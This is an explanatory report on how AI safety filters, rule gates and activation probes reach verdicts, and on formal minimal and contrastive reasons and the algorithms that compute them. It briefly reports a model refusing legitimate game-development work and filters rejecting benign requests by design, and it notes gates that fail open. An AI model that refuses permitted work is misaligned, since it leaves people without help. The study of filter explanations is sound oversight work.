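# Explaining why AI safety filters reject or admit outputs, and reusing those explanations

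## What is a safety filter, and what counts as a reason for its verdict?

A safety filter is a model or a set of rules that decides whether to allow an AI system's output, or the request or action behind it. Companies that run chatbots use filters to stop requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Companies that let AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling other software) handle refunds or customer records use them to stop actions the agent has no authority to take. The filter is separate from the system it guards, which is easy to miss from outside because a chatbot can also decline a request itself. A billing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between a filter blocking a request and the model declining it, though the caller receives the same label, "refusal", in both cases.

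Mathematically a filter is a function. It takes an input $x$ and returns one of two verdicts:

$$f(x) \in \{\text{admit}, \text{reject}\}$$

The input to a safety filter may be one message, a whole conversation, or a proposed action with all its details. One way to explain the filter's verdict, taken from research on classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), is to give the smallest set of facts about the input that guarantees that verdict. Such a reason would be worth keeping, since the same facts might also decide later cases or still guarantee the verdict after the filter is updated. How far a reason can be reused in these ways depends partly on how the filter works and partly on what one means by a reason.

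### Four common forms

Many filters are classifiers trained on labelled text. Staff collect thousands of messages, mark each one safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a model to reproduce the marks. The classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the unsafe examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English, and generates training examples from it. The rules behind Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making Schedule 1 chemicals. These classifiers can be small. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, describes one with 395 million parameters that condenses the whole text into a single list of numbers and uses it to predict whether the request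 is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the system complied.

Other filters are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and the content to judge, and produces a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) followed by a conclusion. An operator can change the filter by editing the policy, without retraining the model. In Na's notation, the model first generates a chain $r$ from the input $x$ and then a verdict $y$ from both, so that $P(r, y \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$. Generating the chain takes computing time, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal version should review. A separate literature examines how accurate such filters are and whether the chain accurately reflects how the model reached its verdict.

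When an agent acts through tools, the filter can be a fixed rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database. One of their gates, for an airline, rejects a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make the booking eligible. The agent then receives a structured message giving the reason instead of the tool's result. The gates run in order and the first to reject supplies the reason, so if a call breaks two rules, the agent learns of only one. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made a commercial gate of this type generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a refund only when the user is "John" and the amount is under $500.

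The newest of these forms reads the guarded model from the inside. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. It is cheap because the main model has already done most of the work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from the simplest version:

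$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of activations at the current token, $W$ holds one learned weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports work that led Google to deploy probes against cyberattack requests in its Gemini models. A probe still counts as separate from the system it guards, although it takes that system's activations as input. A refused user can't inspect those activations, and a reason stated in terms of them needs translating before anyone can use it.

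Real deployments combine these forms. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade in which the probe admits a request when its score is low, rejects it when the score is high, and passes everything in between to a language model. Anthropic's probe also screens all traffic, but it can only escalate a suspicious exchange to a stronger stage, which gives the final verdict. A rule gate can also include a classifier. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that use a content-safety score. Anyone asking why such a system rejected something must first establish which component made the decision.

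### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most trained filters produce a score $s(x)$, which is higher for inputs that look more harmful. The operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the filter rejects $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$.

A filter can reject harmless material, which is a false positive, or admit harmful material, which is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter rejects, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it admits. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Reducing both requires a filter that scores inputs better.

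Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing which errors to accept. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false rejections. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Such low targets make sense because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of 0.05% for its later system over a month of deployment. At that rate, a service with a million harmless queries a day would still reject 500 of them.

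Operators sometimes accept false rejections on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin": the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to reject some requests that it knows are likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The reason for rejecting a request in the margin lies partly in the request and partly in a decision about where to set the threshold, which the sender had no part in and usually can't see.

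### Three things people call a reason

Suppose a filter scores each message by adding 4 points for "lethal", 2 for "warfarin" (a blood thinner also used as rat poison) and 2 for "dose", and subtracting 1 for "dog". It rejects any message that scores above 4. A woman whose dog has just eaten rat bait writes, "What dose of warfarin is lethal to a dog?" Her message scores 4 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 7, so the filter rejects it.

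The filter reached its verdict because three words brought the total above 4, even after "dog" subtracted a point. Her emergency did not affect the verdict because the filter had no way to detect it.

If the written policy forbids help with poisoning people or animals but expressly allows veterinary emergencies, the filter should admit her message. The policy contains no reason to reject it, even though the filter's arithmetic worked as designed.

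The filter does not detect whether a message is about killing a dog, so "The message asks how to kill a dog with poison" does not give the reason for its verdict, even though many readers would find it persuasive. "How much rat bait would kill a terrier?" scores 0 and passes, while a pharmacology student's question about why a high dose of warfarin is lethal scores 8 and is rejected.

The persuasive sentence lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the verdict. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility and from whether the verdict was right. A faithful explanation of a bad verdict may look absurd, which is useful to know. The risk of a plausible but unfaithful explanation is most obvious with filters that write their own reasoning because, as Na argues, the text may justify a verdict the model had already reached.

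Today, a refused caller is mostly told which area of policy was involved. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer whose request triggers a classifier receives a category such as "cyber" and a line such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The line doesn't identify the features that made the classifier fire. It doesn't establish that the request was harmful either, since, as the same page warns, benign cybersecurity work can also trigger the category. The wording isn't stable, and Anthropic advises developers to display the text but not to build software that depends on it. That instability alone makes the line a poor candidate for a reason to store and apply to later cases.

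Rule gates come closest to matching the stated reason for a verdict with its cause, because the rule in force is what causes the verdict. But the rule may not match what was intended, since the intention has to be turned into code. For example, AWS lets customers write a policy in English and converts it automatically into Cedar, its policy language. If the conversion is faulty, the gate will enforce the wrong policy.

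### Four kinds of explanation

Explanations of a verdict come in four main kinds, all stated in terms of features. A feature may be a word, a field of a tool call (such as the refund amount) or an internal concept recovered from a model's activations.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the verdict whatever values the other features take. In the toy filter, "lethal" and "warfarin" together give 6 points, and the remaining words can lower the total by at most 1. The total stays above 4, so those two words are enough for a rejection. The pair is a minimal reason because neither word is enough on its own.

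Someone else might want to know what would have to change. A contrastive reason is a smallest set of features such that some change to them alone reverses the verdict. Removing "lethal" from the woman's message lowers the total to 3, so the filter admits it. Removing "warfarin" instead leaves 5, so the filter still rejects it. "Warfarin" can therefore belong to a set that forces the rejection even though removing it alone doesn't reverse the verdict.

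Importance scores give each feature a number for how strongly it pushed towards one verdict or the other. For a filter that only adds up points, the points themselves (4, 2, 2 and −1) can serve as the scores. In a large neural network, the effect of one word depends on the words around it, so the scores have to be estimated using a method that makes assumptions about this dependence. Scores are easy to read as a ranked list, but they aren't enough to determine which features together would produce the verdict, because that also depends on the threshold.

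The last kind, a rationale, is what most people would recognise as an explanation, such as highlighted words or text that the filter outputs as its reason. It is the only one of the four kinds that, by definition, need not tell us anything about how the filter behaves. The sentence about killing a dog with poison is a bad rationale.

Which of these is wanted depends on who is asking. A refused user mostly wants to know what to change, or whether to complain. The trigger may be something she never typed, because for two recent Claude models the classifiers also review memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Without an explanation, people guess. When game developers reported that Claude was refusing work on their own projects, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*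 suggested that the cause might be a rule against recreating existing games. The wording of that rule came from a single Twitter user, and Anthropic had not confirmed it. If the rule is real, it may be an instruction to the model and unrelated to any filter.

An auditor cares more about whether verdicts rest on grounds that the policy allows than about any single message. Explanations for auditors therefore need to be faithful more than readable, and records matter too. AWS logs every decision its gate enforces. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude writes a short assessment after a response, which can include a reason for flagging the conversation. Users don't see these assessments. An auditor could use them, but they aren't filter verdicts because they don't block anything.

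Engineers who repair false rejections want a still broader reason, one that many wrong verdicts share. An engineer who saw the toy filter's pair, "lethal" and "warfarin", would know why pharmacology students keep complaining and could help them all with one correction.

Anyone who keeps an explanation for later use has to allow for two kinds of change. An input shift is a change in the mix or kind of inputs while the filter stays the same. For example, a probe trained on short prompts may begin to receive very long ones, a case that Kramár and colleagues found hard for existing probes. A filter change is retraining, a new threshold, a new policy or replacement by another filter. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that Anthropic had rewritten its biology rules and retrained the classifier on them.

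## What does a minimal reason guarantee?

Imagine a filter on the messages that a company's AI assistant sends for its staff. The filter checks four yes-or-no features of each message: whether it contains credentials such as a password ($C$), whether its destination is external ($E$), whether it contains personal data ($P$), and whether the sender lacks authorisation to share such data ($U$). A credentials rule rejects any message that takes credentials to an external destination. A personal-data rule rejects any message in which a sender without authorisation shares personal data. Writing $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or":

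$$f(x) = \text{reject} \iff (C \wedge E) \vee (P \wedge U)$$

Four yes-or-no features allow 16 possible cases. Each rule rejects 4 of them and one case breaks both rules, so the filter rejects 7 and admits 9.

In the case that breaks both rules, a contractor without authorisation asks the assistant to email a list of customers' home addresses to someone outside the company, with a database password pasted at the top. The password and the external destination, $\{C, E\}$, are enough for a rejection, so the email would still be rejected if the addresses were deleted or the contractor were authorised. The personal data and the missing authorisation, $\{P, U\}$, are also enough on their own.

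### Definitions and competing names

Let $F$ be the set of all features and $x$ the case that the filter has judged. A set $S \subseteq F$ is a sufficient reason for the verdict $f(x)$ if

$$\forall x' : \big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x') = f(x)$$

Every case that matches $x$ on the features in $S$ gets the same verdict as $x$. The reason includes the values of those features. For example, "credentials present, destination external" is a reason to reject, but the same two features with other values may be part of a reason to admit.

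A sufficient reason $S$ is minimal if $S \setminus \{i\}$ is not sufficient for any $i$ in $S$. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that testing one removal at a time is enough, because fixing more features never undoes a guarantee. If a smaller subset of $S$ were sufficient, $S$ with some single feature removed would be sufficient too.

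Every verdict has at least one minimal reason. The complete list of features is always sufficient, since only $x$ matches it. We can then remove features until removing any other would make the list insufficient.

A contrastive reason is a set $T \subseteq F$ such that some $x'$ agrees with $x$ on every feature outside $T$ but has $f(x') \neq f(x)$, and no proper subset of $T$ has this property. The features outside $T$ are therefore not sufficient for the verdict.

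A minimal reason has several names in the literature. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) called it a PI-explanation in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. PI stands for "prime implicant", a term from logic. An implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees an outcome, and it is prime if removing any condition would lose the guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) arrived at the same concept in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to assumptions that would account for it, so it is also called an "abductive explanation". Marques-Silva (2022) traces the field to two teams working independently in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*.

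Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, then renamed the PI-explanation a "sufficient reason". Their sufficient reasons are minimal by definition, but in this report a sufficient reason may contain features it doesn't need, which can confuse readers who move between papers. Huang and colleagues call the kind used here a "weak" abductive explanation.

### Every contrastive reason meets every minimal reason

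The contractor's email has four contrastive reasons: $\{C, P\}$, $\{C, U\}$, $\{E, P\}$ and $\{E, U\}$. The email passes only if it is changed so that neither rule applies, for instance by deleting both the password and the addresses. If only the password is deleted, the personal-data rule still applies.

Each of the four contrastive reasons shares a feature with $\{C, E\}$ and a feature with $\{P, U\}$. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares a member with every set in the collection. Building on work by Reiter in the 1980s, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that, for any verdict, the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal reasons, and the minimal reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons.

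If $T$ shares no feature with some minimal reason $S$, then changing the features in $T$ leaves every feature in $S$ unchanged. Since $S$ guarantees the verdict, the verdict cannot change. If $T$ shares a feature with every minimal reason, then the features outside $T$ contain no complete minimal reason. They are therefore not sufficient to guarantee the verdict, so some change to the features in $T$ must reverse it.

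The full list of sufficient reasons can therefore be worked out from the full list of contrastive reasons, and vice versa. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), finding the contrastive reasons first and using them to derive the smallest sufficient reason is often faster than searching for it directly.

A feature absent from every minimal reason is therefore also absent from every contrastive reason. For example, suppose a message from an authorised sender takes a password outside the company and also contains personal data. Its only minimal reason is $\{C, E\}$. The personal data is irrelevant to this verdict, although it looks risky and a person writing up the rejection might well mention it. The password and the destination are each necessary because they appear in every minimal reason (there is only one), so changing either alone reverses the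 verdict.

### Why admitting takes a different kind of reason

The filter rejects a message if it breaks any rule and admits it only if it breaks none. A reason for admitting a message therefore has to contain something that rules out a credentials violation and something that rules out a personal-data violation.

| Message | Verdict | Minimal reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks both rules | Reject | $\{C,E\}$, $\{P,U\}$ | $\{C,P\}$, $\{C,U\}$, $\{E,P\}$, $\{E,U\}$ |
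| Credentials sent outside; personal data from an authorised sender | Reject | $\{C,E\}$ | $\{C\}$, $\{E\}$ |
| Credentials sent inside the company; no personal data; authorised sender | Admit | $\{E,P\}$, $\{E,U\}$ | $\{E\}$, $\{P,U\}$ |
| None of the four features present | Admit | $\{C,P\}$, $\{C,U\}$, $\{E,P\}$, $\{E,U\}$ | $\{C,E\}$, $\{P,U\}$ |

The top and bottom rows mirror each other. A message with none of the four features gets through because, for example, it has no credentials and no personal data, and the filter stops only messages that fully break a rule.

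With two rules of two features each, reasons for both verdicts happen to have the same length, but this changes as an operator adds rules. With eight rules built on sixteen separate features, a reason to reject would still need two features, while a reason to admit would need eight. A message with none of the sixteen features would have $2^8 = 256$ minimal reasons for its admission. In practice rules share features, which shortens the list, since the absence of credentials defeats every rule about credentials at once. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports minimal reasons of two to three features for rejections and three to six for admissions in a policy with eight overlapping blocking rules.

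The asymmetry depends on how a filter combines its rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a gate that admits an agent's tool call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition matches and no error occurs. A single matching prohibition is enough to reject a call. But when the gate rejects a call because no permit applies, the reason must rule out every permit that might have applied, so it can be as long as a reason for admitting.

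When a gate built by Reddy and colleagues crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through, which is the opposite of what *LEANGUARD* does. An admission by that system may therefore have no reason in the features of the call, so it does not prove that the call passed every rule.

### How many reasons, and how many cases each one covers

A minimal reason is one that would stop being a reason if any feature were removed, but it isn't necessarily the smallest reason. Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides university admissions from four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. An applicant with all four has three minimal reasons. One is work experience and good grades. The other two have three features each: work experience, first application and exam, or first application, exam and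 grades. Someone who starts with all four features and deletes the grades first will therefore end up with a three-feature reason and no sign that a two-feature one exists. Finding a smallest reason is generally computationally harder than finding a minimal one.

A single decision can have many minimal reasons. When a rule-based filter rejects a message, there is one for each rule the message breaks, or more if rules interact. Filters that add up evidence produce more, because many different combinations can push the total over the threshold. If a filter rejects any message with at least 9 of 16 equally weighted warning signs, then a message with all 16 has 11,440 minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing nine. The real classifiers that researchers have examined are less extreme. Shih and colleagues trained one to predict the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16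 votes, and found 30 minimal reasons for its classification of one Republican, the shortest two of which contained nine votes each.

Any one of these reasons carries the full guarantee, whichever case it came from. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two cases which share a reason must receive the same verdict. What varies is how many cases a reason applies to, which is its coverage:

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \Pr\big(x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\big)$$

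If all 16 cases in the message filter are equally likely, $\{C, E\}$ has a coverage of 4 in 16, because it fixes two features and leaves four combinations of the other two. $\{P, U\}$ also covers 4 cases. Both include the email that breaks both rules, so together they cover 7 cases, which are all the cases the filter rejects. A sufficient reason that listed all four features would cover only 1. When features are yes-or-no and cases are equally likely, dropping a feature from a reason doubles its coverage, which is the practical argument for requiring minimal reasons.

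Real messages are not equally likely. If one message in ten thousand sends credentials outside the company, $\{C, E\}$ covers 0.01% of the traffic.

A short reason may also cover few cases. When a feature has many possible values, a reason fixes it to the single value it had in the original case. If all values are equally likely, a reason that fixes one feature with twelve values covers a twelfth of the cases, while a reason that fixes three yes-or-no features covers an eighth. One rule in the policy that Arunkumar and colleagues studied blocks sending credentials to either of two destinations with any of three outbound tools. A reason taken from that rule for one request names one destination and one tool, so it doesn't cover a request that sends the same password to the same place with a different tool, even though the same rule blocks it. Covering the whole rule would take six such reasons.

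### What the guarantee leaves out

A minimal reason guarantees only what the filter's verdict will be, given the features. That verdict can still be wrong, as it was for the woman whose dog had eaten rat bait.

The features can be wrong too. If the software that looks for credentials misses a password, $C$ is "no" for that message, and every reason derived from the filter's logic will be based on that error. *LEANGUARD* includes a proof that every call it allows satisfies the formal policy. According to the paper, safety follows only if the gate's observations match the real state of the system and every call that matters passes through the gate. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the specification that people reviewed.

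A reason may also rest on grounds that the people who wrote the policy would reject. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a classifier admits Susan, a student who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Her exam and grades are one minimal reason for the verdict, and her exam and hometown are another. Both are correct, but an admissions office that reported only the first would hide the classifier's bias towards applicants from rich towns. The verdict itself isn't biased, since Susan would have been admitted from any hometown, but the second reason is enough to show that the classifier is biased. An auditor who sees only one minimal reason per verdict can miss that bias.

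A minimal reason also does not describe the steps the filter took. Marques-Silva's survey uses a short list of rules for deciding whether an animal is a dolphin: if it has gills, no; otherwise, if it has many teeth, yes; otherwise, if its length is 4, no; otherwise, yes. An animal with no gills, few teeth and a length of 5 matches none of the three conditions, so it gets the default "yes". The minimal reason is "no gills, length 5". The list checked the teeth, but the reason omits them because the same animal with many teeth would have got "yes" at the second rule. Two filters that agree on every case have the same minimal reasons, however differently they work inside.

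The requirement "whatever values the other features take" can be too strict because it includes combinations that never occur. If the company's software only ever attached credentials to external messages, $C$ alone would determine the decision in practice, but the definition would still require $\{C, E\}$ because it also covers internal messages with credentials. Researchers have begun to restrict the definition to inputs that can actually arise, and the guarantee then depends on whether they have described those inputs correctly.

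Finally, a fully correct reason may still be of little use to a person. One of the two shortest reasons for classifying that member of Congress as a Republican consists of yes votes on four issues, including aid to El Salvador and a freeze on physicians' fees, and no votes on five others, including a ban on anti-satellite tests. No vote can be removed from the list, but the list doesn't explain why it contains those nine votes and not another nine. A sender whose message the filter refused has a more pressing problem, because a true reason may not show her what to change, as *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows.

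## How is a minimal reason computed and proved?

The usual way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features of the case and try removing them one at a time. Marques-Silva traces this method, the deletion algorithm, to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

### The deletion algorithm

For a case $x$ with $n$ features, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Let $S$ be the set of all features.
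2. Pick a feature $i$ that has not yet had a turn, and check whether $S \setminus \{i\}$ is sufficient.
3. If it is, remove $i$ from $S$. If it isn't, keep $i$ for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn, then return $S$.

The final set $S$ is sufficient because the algorithm removes a feature only after checking that the remaining features are sufficient without it. $S$ is also minimal. For each feature $i$ that the algorithm kept, it held some set $S'$ when it checked $i$ and found that $S' \setminus \{i\}$ was not sufficient. Since $S$ lies inside $S'$, $S \setminus \{i\}$ lies inside $S' \setminus \{i\}$. Removing more features can't make an insufficient set sufficient, so $S \setminus \{i\}$ isn't sufficient either. The algorithm takes $n$ checks, one per feature.

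The contractor's email, which broke both the credentials rule and the personal-data rule, gives a different answer depending on the order:

| Turn | Order $C, E, P, U$ | Order $P, U, C, E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\{E,P,U\}$ is sufficient: drop $C$ | $\{C,E,U\}$ is sufficient: drop $P$ |
| 2 | $\{P,U\}$ is sufficient: drop $E$ | $\{C,E\}$ is sufficient: drop $U$ |
| 3 | $\{U\}$ is not sufficient: keep $P$ | $\{E\}$ is not sufficient: keep $C$ |
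| 4 | $\{P\}$ is not sufficient: keep $U$ | $\{C\}$ is not sufficient: keep $E$ |
| Result | $\{P,U\}$ | $\{C,E\}$ |

In this example, the first feature removed determines the explanation, because once a rule has lost one of its features, only the other rule can still guarantee the rejection. Whoever sets the order therefore decides whether the contractor is told about the password or the addresses, even though both answers are correct.

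*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is unsound to save time by testing all the features separately and then dropping every one that passed. The filter still rejects the email if $C$ alone is free to change, or if $P$ alone is. If both are free, only $\{E, U\}$ stays fixed, which does not guarantee rejection.

QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, saves checks in a sound way by dropping features in blocks. It splits the list in half and checks whether the first half is sufficient. If so, the whole second half goes after a single check. If not, the algorithm works out which features of the second half it needs alongside the first, holds those fixed, and then searches the first half in the same way. To find a reason with $k$ of the $n$ features, it needs at most about

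$$2k \log_2(n/k) + 2k$$

checks. For a reason with 4 features out of 1,000, that is about 72 checks, where deletion would take 1,000. The advantage disappears for long reasons. If the reason contains half the features, the bound is $2n$, twice what deletion needs.

Both methods can start from any sufficient set of features, not only the full list. Ignatiev and colleagues pointed out that one can therefore take an explanation from a quick, unproved method, check it, and shorten it. A suggested reason with five features takes one check to confirm and five more to make minimal.

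### What answers each check

A set $S$ is insufficient exactly when some input $x'$ agrees with $x$ on every feature in $S$ but gets the other verdict. Each check therefore searches for such a counterexample, and a feature can be dropped only after proving that none exists.

For a small rule gate, a program can try every case. To check $\{P, U\}$ in the message filter, it tries the four combinations of $C$ and $E$. Twenty free yes-or-no features give about a million combinations, which is still easy. Sixty give about $10^{18}$, which is too many to list.

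A decision tree, which sorts a case by testing one feature after another, doesn't require listing. The program checks each path that ends in the other verdict to see whether one of the fixed features rules it out. If every such path is ruled out, the set is sufficient. The resulting reason can be much shorter than the path the case took. Marques-Silva gives a small tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one position is tested on five squares, although two of them are enough to guarantee the result.

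For rule lists and collections of trees, researchers use a SAT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The formula is true when the features in $S$ have their original values and the verdict is different. If the solver proves that no values make it true, $S$ is sufficient. Finding a minimal reason for these models is computationally hard in theory, but Marques-Silva reports that solvers do it efficiently in practice, and that modern ones routinely settle formulas with millions of variables.

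Computing and proving a minimal reason for a neural network's output requires a verifier, a program that proves statements about the output over a whole range of inputs. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A verifier can answer questions about such a network exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Verifiers therefore often compute bounds on the output instead, which is faster.

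*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this using a tiny network with three inputs and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the first class scores 15 and the second scores 46, so the network picks the second. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first input varies between 0 and 1, the first class scores between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are sufficient for the network to pick the second class.

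The method saves time by merging units that behave alike, which gives a smaller network with looser bounds. When only the third input is fixed, the merged network gives output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the check is inconclusive, even though the third input is sufficient. The method then splits some of the merged units again, which narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55. These no longer overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient, and the network is still smaller than the original.

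When a check is inconclusive, the algorithm preserves the guarantee by treating the result as a "no" and keeping the feature. *VeriX* (2022) explains that the resulting set is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. Proving that a set is minimal requires a verifier that always reaches an answer.

### The smallest reason, and the easy case of linear filters

Deletion finds a minimal reason, which may be longer than the smallest one. Marques-Silva describes a method for finding a smallest reason, based on the hitting sets that link minimal and contrastive reasons. The method guesses a small set of features and checks whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample shows a group of features whose change reversed the verdict, and any sufficient set must include at least one of them. The next guess is the smallest set that includes a feature from every group found so far.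 The first guess to pass is a smallest reason, because every smaller set misses some group. The number of guesses can become very large.

| Filter | One minimal reason | A smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score with a threshold | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-hard |
| Neural network with ReLU units | $n$ checks, each a hard problem | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-hard) |

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) credits the results in the last column to a 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues. $\Sigma_2^p$ stands for a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the NP-complete ones. Even if every sufficiency check were instant, searching through the possible sets would still be hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that for ReLU networks, guaranteeing a set within a factor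 of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ of the smallest is just as hard as finding the smallest. With 10,000 features, such a set could be almost 100 times as large as the smallest.

These are worst-case results, so many real cases may still be solvable. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that for decision trees and some kinds of logic circuit, finding a smallest reason takes only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. This is encouraging for models of moderate size because SAT solvers perform well in practice.

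Linear filters, which add up points and compare the total with a threshold, are easy because each feature has a fixed worst case. Let $d_i$ be the most that the score could fall if feature $i$ were free to change. A set $S$ is then sufficient for a rejection exactly when

$$\sum_{i \notin S} d_i < s(x) - \tau$$

The left side is the total damage the free features could do, and the right side is the gap between the score and the threshold. We can find a smallest reason by sorting the features by $d_i$ and keeping those with the largest values until the rest can no longer push the score across the threshold. No other set of the same size leaves less possible damage, so if this one fails, no set of that size or smaller can work. Sorting is the slowest step and takes roughly $n \log n$ time.

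The message about the dog and the rat poison scored 7 against a threshold of 4, which leaves room for a drop of 3. Removing "lethal" would lower the score by 4, and removing "warfarin" or "dose" would lower it by 2 each. Removing "dog" would raise the score, so its $d_i$ is 0. If the algorithm keeps only "lethal", removing the other words could still lower the score by 4, which is more than 3. Keeping "warfarin" as well reduces the possible drop to 2, so the two words are a smallest reason.

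The simplest probe in Cunningham and colleagues' work is also linear, since it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Given a range for every activation, the same sorting would produce a smallest reason for the probe's score at one token. But that reason would be a list of activations, and the proof would treat them as independent. The guarded model computes them all from the same text, so many of the combinations the proof covers could never occur.

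### Reasons for not deciding

Some classifiers have two thresholds and abstain when the score falls between them. The literature calls this a "reject option", which is confusing here because abstaining doesn't block anything. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe passes messages with middling scores to a language model. An engineer might want to know why a message went to this slower, more expensive stage.

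Suppose the toy filter admits messages that score below 3, rejects those above 5, and sends the rest to a language model. "What is the usual dose of warfarin?" scores 4 and goes to the language model. Removing either "warfarin" or "dose" would lower the score to 2, and adding "lethal" would raise it to 8. Adding "dog" would lower it only to 3, so the message would still go to the language model. The minimal reason is therefore that "warfarin" and "dose" are present and "lethal" is absent.

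A reason for abstaining has to stop the score from crossing either threshold. A feature that can move the score only a little toward one threshold may move it a lot toward the other, so sorting features by a single number no longer works. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) keeps the fast sorting method for cases that get a verdict and uses integer programming, a general technique for optimising yes-or-no choices, for abstentions. This formulation is NP-hard, but on ten public datasets it ran faster than an earlier method that didn't guarantee the smallest reason. Reasons for abstaining tended to be longer than reasons for a verdict.

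### Why text is so much harder

A filter that reads a message of 100 tokens has 100 features, so deletion needs only 100 checks. The difficulty lies in each check. If the filter's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of that length is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

Fixing ten of the tokens still leaves about $10^{423}$ possible sequences. A verifier's proof has to cover all of them, but the verifier doesn't check them one by one.

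Even with unlimited computing power, minimal reasons might not be very useful. The free tokens can take any values, including ones that turn a request for poison into a line from a detective novel or an example in a safety manual. If the filter responds to context at all, some of these values will probably reverse its verdict. A minimal reason could then include most of the message, and it would hardly ever match another message.

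### Proofs about nearby inputs

Researchers have made the problem easier by considering only inputs close to the original. A set $S$ is a distance-restricted sufficient reason if

$$\forall x' : \big(\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ and } x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in S\big) \Rightarrow f(x') = f(x)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Each check then becomes a test of adversarial robustness, which asks whether a small change to an input can flip the verdict. Researchers had already built many tools for that problem. The hitting-set relationship survives as well, according to *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), so minimal reasons and contrastive reasons within the same distance still determine each other.

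The restriction made it feasible to compute reasons for larger networks. Exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of ReLU units, while *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) reports reasons for networks with several hundred. For text, La Malfa and colleagues had already proposed robust minimal sets of words in 2021. They worked with small classifiers and measured the distance between words using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network.

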